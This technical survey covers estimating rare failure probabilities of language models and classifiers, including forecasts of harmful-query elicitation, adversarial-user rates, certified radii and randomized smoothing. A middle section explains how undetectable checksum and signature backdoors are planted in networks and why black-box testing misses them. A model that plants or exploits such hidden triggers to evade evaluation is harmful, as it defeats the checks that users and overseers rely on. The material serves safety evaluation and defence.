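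Both estimators return zero unless they find a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton illustrate this weakness with a hypothetical model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, $2^{-256}$.

They try to avoid the search with their own method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which the model computes a score for every possible next token.

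1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the activations.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the direction that leads most directly to the target token, and split each activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and report the share that would produce the target.

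Sorting the values of $a$ avoids checking each pair. The method helps most when both parts contribute equally to the failure. In an idealised example with two normal variables, a one-in-a-billion event then needs about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If the failure depends on $a$ alone, there is no gain.

Step 4 is the weak point because it treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, when step 2 has only made them uncorrelated. If either $a$ or $b$ were zero in every real activation, the two parts could still be uncorrelated, but step 4 would produce many combinations in which both are large, and no prompt leads to any of them.

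Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura-Saito loss, $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjust each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. This table shows the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

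| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the lowest loss on the four-layer model, 1.48, is about what an estimate eleven times too high would produce. The importance sampler that treats positions separately does better on the one-layer model, while the one that samples whole prompts does better on the two larger models. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens. QLD improves with more samples, but its loss levels off above that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem.

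These estimates all lack error bounds, and they concern a kind of failure that is easy to prevent in practice. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out, while the failures that matter usually involve long answers or actions in the world.

### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same models and prompt distributions. Text does not allow small moves, so they run multilevel splitting on the activations, which are continuous. The score is the target token's margin over the strongest competing token. They fit a probability distribution to 65,536 recorded activations, then take a population of 2,000 activations through rising score levels. About 40% survive each round, so estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes about 23 rounds. Between rounds,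 the method attempts 900 moves on each activation, and these moves drift towards values that are likely under the fitted distribution.

The result is an estimate of the failure probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution that real prompts produce. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any prompt. The estimate can depend heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution. In a small test on hexadecimal prompts, a normal distribution made the estimate at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the target tokens. With a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability, the share fell to 8% in the version that Parulekar and Liu adopted. Running the program again does not reveal these errors. Estimates for the same token varied far less across five runs than the errors varied between tokens.

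Parulekar and Liu also object to Wu and Hilton's fitted curve, because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has when an estimate is actually needed. They replace the loss with one that stays finite at zero:

$$B(p \mid \hat p) = \int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much more the loss penalizes estimates that are too low than ones that are too high. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura-Saito loss, and $\alpha = 1.5$ gives the same loss for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. The average over tokens weights each loss so that rare and less rare tokens count about equally.

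| Model | Splitting, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha=2$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting beats or nearly matches QLD when the loss penalizes errors in both directions equally, and QLD does better when the loss penalizes underestimates more. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. For example, suppose one estimator is always ten times too high, and another is exactly right nine times out of ten and 100 times too low otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0$, their average losses are 3.0 and 1.6 at $\alpha = 1.5$, which penalizes both directions equally. At $\alpha = 2$, which penalizes underestimates more, the ranking reverses, with losses of 1.4 and 9.4.

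There is good reason to prefer the second measure when deciding whether a model is safe to release. But QLD does better on that measure largely because it is biased upward, and multiplying another estimator's results by a safety factor would add a similar bias.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ also strongly affects the loss of methods that return zero. At $\alpha = 2$, Parulekar and Liu set it to $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, so the loss for a zero estimate is about 3,000 when the token's true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 30 million when it is $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling often returns zero, which accounts for most of its average losses of 84,000 to 540,000.

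The true probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a relative error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$, although it kept its advantage when they gave the rarest remaining tokens extra weight. Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds, and tested the method only on these small models.

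### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, study full-size models and keep both sources of randomness. They try to predict from a test set how bad the worst query will be among the far larger number that a deployed model receives.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for large $n$ the tail may follow the Gumbel distribution. If so, after a change of scale, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extrapolate to larger $n$.

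Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $e^{-16}$, about one in 9 million, and the one-in-1,000 query has $e^{-8}$, about one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold step, the forecast is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, for the one-in-10,000 query and $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, for the one-in-100,000 query. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably show no failure, although the forecast is that a few queries in a larger deployment will fail often.

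The main experiment covers requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants. To limit computation, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a query produces one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

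The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a single curve to all the queries, instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

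Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate, with average errors of 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of six or seven. The simpler method was off by more than three orders of magnitude.

In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers per query and counted those with a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but errors had less room to be large because a few hundred answers cannot measure very small probabilities. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

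All of these results are estimates, and Jones and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas a billion-query deployment is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. The method also assumes that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. If one query in a million contains an unusual phrase that makes the model misbehave, the ten highest values among 1,000 ordinary queries give no information about that failure. Splitting can similarly miss a failure region that lies away from the path of rising scores.

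### When some users are attackers

For a service with many users, the failure probability depends on how many of them are trying to cause a failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, therefore treat the share of adversarial users, $\eta$, as a quantity to set explicitly. If adversarial users cause a violation with probability $v_a$ per turn of conversation and ordinary users with probability $v_b$, the overall rate is

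$$p(\eta) = \eta\, v_a + (1-\eta)\, v_b.$$

If adversarial users cause violations in $v_a = 5\%$ of their turns and ordinary users in $v_b = 10^{-6}$ of theirs, an adversarial share of 1% gives about one violation in 2,000 turns, and a share of 0.1% gives about one in 20,000. Below a share of roughly one in 50,000, ordinary users cause most of the violations. An evaluator who can test the two groups separately needs only a few hundred adversarial conversations to estimate $v_a$ roughly. The evaluator can then combine $v_a$ and $v_b$ to calculate the overall violation rate for any adversarial share, but it is difficult to show that $v_b$ is as low as one in a million.

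SCARCE uses subset simulation, a close relative of multilevel splitting, and builds its score from labelled examples. The score uses the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, to measure how close a new conversation is to known failures. SCARCE estimates how often this score is high, then multiplies that rate by precision divided by recall. Precision is the share of high-scoring conversations that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that score high. With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, the true rate is 1.6 times the rate of high scores. Precision changes with the mix of users, so the correction has to be measured again for each share of adversarial users.

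Wang and colleagues report that, over five turns of conversation, their estimates differ from reference probabilities by 2.6% on average when the adversarial share is 0.1% or more. The reference probabilities are themselves uncertain, with intervals that extend 27.9% either side on average. If those are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimator would differ from an independently sampled reference by about 11% on average. The closer agreement they report suggests that the estimates and references share some data, and is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate to within a few percent. On a second collection of attacks, in a different style, the average error was 2.93% after the researchers refitted the correction.

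Wang and colleagues also prove that if no level's estimate is too high on average, then with 95% confidence the running estimate is never more than 20 times the probability it is estimating, wherever the program stops. This limits false alarms, but a safety claim needs a limit on how far the true failure probability can exceed the estimate, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

### A proven minimum for one prompt

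A limit on the probability of an unsafe answer can be proven when the prompt is fixed and only the answer is random, but with plain sampling the lower limit is often zero. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues that samples from a version of the model altered to answer unsafely, then reweights the answers. This method needs far fewer samples, but it produces an estimate rather than a proven limit.

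Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error by adding up probabilities computed directly from the model. They treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of any partial answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Under their definition of harm, an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so a harmful beginning counts with its full probability. The total probability of any set of harmful beginnings, none of which continues another, is therefore a lower bound on the true probability of harm.

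Suppose a search finds three such beginnings with probabilities of 2 in a million, 5 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million. The model's failure probability on that prompt is then at least 2.6 in a million, and this bound needs no confidence level. If the true probability is close to the bound, plain sampling would need more than a million answers for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful answer.

To find these beginnings quickly, Nazeri and colleagues use directions in the model's activations that are associated with harmful answers. If a direction is misleading, the search finds less and the lower bound is weaker but still true. They report bounds above zero on state-of-the-art language models. The program or person that labels the answers defines what counts as harm, so any labelling mistakes affect the bound.

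The same tree could in principle give an upper bound on the failure probability, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete answers found to be harmless. But to show that the failure probability is below one in a million, the search would have to find harmless answers that together hold more than 99.9999% of the probability. For all but very short answers, that probability is spread over too many wordings to list.

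## Why a tiny failure probability does not rule out a nearby failure

Most of the estimates so far measure how common failures are. Someone who relies on a network may also want to know whether any failure exists and how far the nearest one is from a particular input. The failure probability does not determine either. But if a verifier proves that a region around an input is safe, the nearest failure must lie outside that region.

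The toy classifier's failures fill a strip about 0.0005 wide along one edge of the unit square, so the reading (0.2, 0.5) is about 0.8 away from the nearest failure. Suppose another classifier fails on 1,000 vertical lines, each 0.0000005 wide and spaced 0.001 apart. If readings are spread evenly over the square, its failure probability is also 0.0005, but every reading is within about 0.0005 of a failure. Thinner lines would lower the failure probability without moving the lines apart, so a small failure probability can't guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest failure. It can imply a maximum distance, because failures with a given probability can't all be far from typical inputs.

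### The farthest a failure can be

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with an image that a network classifies correctly and add Gaussian noise, an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each input value. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misclassifies the noisy image. If $p$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest misclassified input is at most

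$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For $p = 10^{-6}$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about −4.75, so at least half of the noisy images have a failure within $4.75\sigma$.

The bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states for noise with $\sigma = 1$. If a set has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the points within distance $\eta$ of it have probability at least $\Phi(a+\eta)$. Setting $\eta = -a$ gives $\Phi(0)$, which is one half. The bound is exact for half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

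The inequality holds for any network, but only for Gaussian noise with the same spread in every direction and for Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). It also requires the failure probability to be at least $p$. A test that only shows the failure probability to be below one in a million doesn't imply that a failure is nearby, since there may be no failures at all.

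A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. The squared noise on each value averages $\sigma^2$, so the noise has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or $388\sigma$. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) describes such noise as roughly uniform over a sphere of that radius. The $4.75\sigma$ distance to a flat boundary does not grow with the number of inputs, because reaching the boundary only requires moving in one direction, and the noise along any single direction is one normal draw. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of $4.75\sigma$ spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than a third of one of the 256 brightness levels. The noise has a standard deviation of about 25 levels.

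This limit grows very slowly as failures become rarer. It is $6\sigma$ at $p = 10^{-9}$ and $7\sigma$ at $p = 10^{-12}$. For the median distance to reach a tenth of the noise length, $p$ would have to be about $10^{-329}$ or less. In one of their splitting experiments, Webb and colleagues already treated probabilities below about $10^{-109}$ as zero.

### Noisy images and the clean image

The bound concerns noisy images because the inequality measures sets by their probability under the noise, and almost all of that probability lies about $388\sigma$ from the clean image. Suppose a network fails exactly on the inputs more than $391.3\sigma$ from the clean image. About one noisy image in a million fails, and a typical noisy image is $3.4\sigma$ from the nearest failure, as the bound requires, but the clean image is $391.3\sigma$ from it.

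If the failure set is a half-space, as it is for a linear classifier, the clean image is exactly $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from it. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that fails on 1% of noisy images at $\sigma = 0.1$, so its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. The noise has a length of about 0.17 with three inputs, but about 5.54 with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, which is more than twenty times the distance to the nearest error.

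Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well this prediction fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network fails 1% of the time, then used a gradient-guided search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the network returned "miniature poodle" on 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$. If these errors filled a half-space, the nearest would be at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When they searched for any wrong class, they found an error at 0.024. The distances found by search are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error, since the search may miss a closer one.

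A network for handwritten digits, trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, was an exception. It withstood them better than an ordinary network, but in noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ it classified only 78% of images correctly, compared with 97% for the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut the network learned, which was to round pixels towards black or white. Failures can also be close when ordinary tests find none. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes one such result, which depends on how close together the classes lie.

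### A hidden trigger

A malicious trainer can create failures that almost never occur by chance but lie close to every input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a way to adjust a few digits of their application so that the classifier always approves it.

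Their simplest backdoor uses a checksum. The trainer divides the input values into $m$ groups and picks a secret bit for each. A small circuit inside the network checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. The circuit overrides the network's answer when all $m$ results match the secret bits and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A given input matches a random secret with probability $2^{-m}$. Changing the sign of one value flips its group's result, so someone who knows the secret can trigger the backdoor from any input by changing at most one value per group, plus one more value to choose the output.

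Setting $m = 128$ for the 224 by 224 image gives 1,176 values per group. The table compares this trigger with the half-space and the sphere, for noise around a plain grey image on a scale where grey is zero. Every input that activates the trigger counts as a failure.

| Failure set | Failure probability | Limit on the median distance | Noisy image to nearest failure (median) | Clean image to nearest failure |
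|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | $10^{-6}$ | $4.75\sigma$ | $4.75\sigma$ | $4.75\sigma$ |
| Everything outside a sphere | $10^{-6}$ | $4.75\sigma$ | $3.4\sigma$ | $391\sigma$ |
| Checksum trigger | $3 \times 10^{-39}$ | $13\sigma$ | about $0.01\sigma$ | almost 0 |

The trigger is so close because, in a noisy image, the value nearest zero in each group is typically only about $0.001\sigma$ from changing sign. About half of the groups need a sign change, and together these changes move the image by roughly $0.01\sigma$, a thousandth of the distance the inequality allows. A tester would need to draw about $3 \times 10^{38}$ random inputs to expect one activation.

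Someone who inspects the network can read off the checksum's secret. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The network contains only the public key. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and the trigger activates when the signature is valid. Someone who reads the weights may notice the checking circuit, but still cannot find a new input that activates the trigger, even with a collection of triggered inputs.

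### What testing can still establish

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature version is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm that only sends inputs to the network and reads its outputs can tell it from the original, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

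Any efficient test that only queries the network will therefore almost certainly give the same result with the backdoor as without it. Multilevel splitting doesn't help, because the outputs near a trigger are the same as the original network's, so the score doesn't rise as the samples approach the trigger. An upper bound on the failure probability that held for the original network still holds for practical purposes, because the backdoor adds almost nothing to that probability. But someone who knows the trigger can still make the network fail.

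Reading the weights doesn't always reveal a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoor a network with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights. The trainer runs the standard algorithm on the correct data, but draws those weights from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Adding the secret to an input flips the network's answer. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, on which some modern encryption relies. Unlike the signature backdoor, though, this one reveals its secret to anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger.

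This result also limits verifiers. Suppose a training method always produced networks with no failures near any input, and a malicious trainer could produce backdoored networks that nobody could tell apart from them, even from the weights. A sound verifier could never certify the backdoored networks. An efficient one would then also have to refuse almost all of the honest networks, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. A successful proof still holds, since a region that a sound verifier has shown to be free of failures is also free of triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues have constructed such backdoors only for networks with random first-layer weights, and leave open whether the backdoors would survive further training of those weights.

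*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the training examples cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Training has to learn the rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions avoid this limit because they tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which random testing would almost never produce.

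A user can also try to disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the network's output over random noise, which works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the trigger. But a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a trigger that still works despite the noise.

### Inputs by chance and inputs by choice

Webb and colleagues argue that the prevalence of failures is usually a more useful measure than the distance to the nearest one. Most applications can tolerate some risk, and a network large enough to recognise objects in front of a car will almost certainly make some mistakes. The manufacturer then needs to know how often the network fails, and the distance gives little information about that. They concede that distance may matter more when an effective adversary chooses the inputs, because the failures may then lie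 in a set whose probability is zero or too small for their method to find.

How much the failure probability $p$ limits an adversary depends on how the adversary searches. An adversary who can only try $k$ random variations of an input succeeds with probability at most $kp$. This bound does not apply to an adversary who can follow the network's gradients or who holds the signing key.

Ford and colleagues consider the two measures closely connected for ordinary image classifiers, and recommend noise tests partly because they take much less computation than searching for the nearest error. Several published defences against adversarial inputs had only made the standard attacks fail, without removing the errors. None of these defences improved accuracy in noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts about them early. The isoperimetric inequality supports using noise tests to cast doubt on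 a defence, but a good result in noise is not evidence that nearby failures are absent. Training a network to resist nearby attacks can also make other failures more common. On small colour images with severely altered contrast, a network trained this way was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary one.

### Robustness to most changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a training goal between the average case and the worst case. They choose a set of allowed changes to an input, a probability distribution over those changes, and a tolerance $\rho$. The classifier $h$ fails on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if

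$$P_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta) \ne y\big] > \rho,$$

where $\delta$ is a random allowed change. Training tries to minimise the share of images on which this happens. If random changes cause an error 0.5% of the time, the image passes at $\rho = 1\%$, whereas adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst change it can find, would count it as a failure.

"Probabilistically Robust Learning" argues that a few rare changes to the input cause most of the accuracy lost in worst-case training, so ignoring them should recover it. The paper proves that, in certain high-dimensional settings, classifiers trained to withstand most changes can match the most accurate classifier possible. They need no more training examples than ordinary learning, while adversarial training can need arbitrarily many. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, which limited how much each pixel could change, the share of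 images on which the classifier withstood 99% of changes was six percentage points higher than with any other method tested.

The standard is also easy to check. For one image, 299 random changes without an error support the 99% claim at 95% confidence. But an opponent can exploit the failures that the tolerance allows. If the changes are Gaussian noise and the classifier fails on exactly 1% of them, at least half of the noisy images are within $2.33\sigma$ of a failure. A network with the checksum trigger would pass at any tolerance that a tester could check by sampling.

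## How randomized smoothing gets a worst-case radius from random noise

Suppose a network returns "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. By the inequality in the last section, a typical noisy copy is at most $2.33\sigma$ from an input that the network classifies differently. Randomized smoothing returns the network's most common answer over the noisy copies, and the same distance gives its guarantee: no change to the photograph shorter than $2.33\sigma$ can alter that answer.

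### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and define the *smoothed classifier* $g$ as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In words, $g(x)$ is the class that $f$ returns most often when independent Gaussian noise changes every input value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ returns the same class for every input closer to $x$ than

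$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function and distance is Euclidean. $R$ is the *certified radius*. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which could be a network of any size or a program that nobody can inspect. The formula also stays valid with a lower bound in place of $p_A$ and an upper bound in place of $p_B$.

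With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. All we know about $f$ is that it returns class A with probability $p_A$ when the noise is centred on $x$. To prove the guarantee, we need to show that for any change $\delta$ smaller than this radius, $f$ still returns class A more than half the time when the noise is centred on $x+\delta$.

Imagine an opponent who designs $f$ to make this fail. The opponent has to assign class A to a region that has probability $p_A$ under the noise around $x$, and wants that region to have as little probability as possible under the noise around $x+\delta$. The best strategy is to fill the region with the points $z$ where the second density is smallest relative to the first. That ratio is

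$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta^{T}(z-x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies along the direction of $\delta$, and increases in that direction. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, so the worst base classifier is linear. This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.

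Behind that boundary, the noise around $x$ has probability $p_A$. Moving the centre by $\delta$ shifts the noise towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations, which leaves class A with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This worst-case probability is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $p_A$ is 0.99, it falls to 0.91 for a change of length $\sigma$, to 0.63 for $2\sigma$, and to one half for $2.33\sigma$.

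### Why nobody can certify more

The linear classifier in the proof is consistent with everything known about $f$, and its answer changes just beyond the radius. No larger distance can therefore be certified from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for more than two classes, provided that the bounds on $p_A$ and $p_B$ add up to at most 1. Lécuyer and colleagues, who proposed smoothing as a certified defence, and Li and colleagues had earlier proved smaller radii for the same vote shares.

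For a linear base classifier, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. The toy classifier from the first section is nearly linear, since its alarm boundary is a straight line at $x_1 = 0.9995$ for almost the whole height of the square. At the reading (0.7, 0.5) with $\sigma = 0.1$, about 99.86% of noisy readings give "normal", so the certified radius is 0.2995, which is also the distance to the nearest alarm. For a network with curved boundaries, the vote can be stable well beyond the certified radius, but proving this requires more information than the vote shares provide.

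### Certifying one input

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of the input.

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the candidate's probability from that count. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit at confidence level $1-\alpha$ does this, and their experiments use $\alpha = 0.001$.
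4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the candidate with radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because the most common class in a small sample may be the most common partly by luck, and a bound from the same sample would not allow for that. A wrong candidate rarely leads to a false certificate, because the procedure abstains at least 99.9% of the time when the candidate's true probability is one half or less.

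Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies give the candidate. The lower bound is then about 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, and the radius is about 1.16. If pixel values are scaled between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 could move one value across its full range, or 100 values by 25 of the 256 brightness levels each.

Step 4 uses $1-\underline{p}$ as the upper bound on the runner-up's probability, which is loose when the other votes are spread over many classes. If the top class has 60% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the theorem gives a radius of $0.77\sigma$, but the procedure certifies at most $0.25\sigma$ because it assigns the runner-up the remaining 40%. If the top class has 45% and every other class has 5%, the procedure abstains, although the theorem would give a positive radius.

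### The limit on what a sample can certify

If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. This is the first section's formula for a run of tests with no failures, where a failure is now any answer other than the candidate. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is $3.81\sigma$, or about 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$. This is the largest radius the procedure can certify with these settings, even for a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere.

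The table shows how many unanimous copies are needed to certify a larger radius at the same confidence. The times assume 110 seconds per 100,000 copies, the time Cohen and colleagues needed for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Certified radius | Largest share of other answers allowed | Unanimous copies needed | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
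| $3\sigma$ | 0.13% | 5,114 | 6 seconds |
| $4\sigma$ | 0.003% | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| $5\sigma$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 24 million | 7 hours |
| $6\sigma$ | $10^{-9}$ | 7 billion | 89 days |
| $8\sigma$ | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 390,000 years |

Multilevel splitting would estimate such small shares with far fewer runs, but Cohen and colleagues decided against it because it appears to lack a formal guarantee.

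The other way to certify a larger distance is to use more noise, since the radius is proportional to $\sigma$. But more noise makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$. A network trained without such noise classifies noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

### What the certificate covers

With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the verifier's random noise, the procedure either abstains or returns a correct class and radius for $g$. The guarantee covers every change to the input shorter than the radius, including one chosen by an attacker who knows all the network's weights. It requires no assumptions about the input distribution. A deployed system usually receives the input after the attack. If the radius around the received input exceeds the longest change the attacker could have made, the original input lies within that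 radius, so $g$ returns the same class for both.

The certificate gives no such guarantee for the base network. The earlier classifier that fails on thin vertical lines has a failure within about 0.0005 of every reading. If the lines continue outside the square and $\sigma = 0.1$, only about 0.05% of noisy readings land on a line, so the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within 0.33 of any reading. The base network still fails on the lines, so smoothing protects a user only if the system returns the majority vote.

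Ordinary predictions also require sampling, but Cohen and colleagues use far fewer noisy copies for them, with a test that abstains when the leading class isn't clearly ahead. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Each prediction has a small probability of differing from $g$, in addition to the certificate's probability of being wrong. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the class that $g$ returns, but can bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain. A car that relies on the classifier therefore needs a safe fallback for when it abstains.

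*LipNeXt* (2026), which certifies networks without sampling, objects that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. But that rate is easy to reduce. With the same 100,000 copies, lowering $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only shrinks the unanimous radius from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$. The stronger objection in *LipNeXt* is that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. *Lipschitz networks*, whose layers limit how fast the output can change, produce a certificate in a single run. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main advantage of Lipschitz networks over smoothing.

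### From one image to a test set

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues put it, a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy* at a radius $r$, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least $r$.

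Certified accuracy is an average, so unlike a single certificate, it depends on the test set and could be quite different for images from another source. A certified accuracy of 49% means that about half of the test images have a certificate of that size and the correct answer, not that each image has a 49% chance of resisting an attack. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way for the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified. False certificates matter much less, since at most 0.5 are expected among 500 images.

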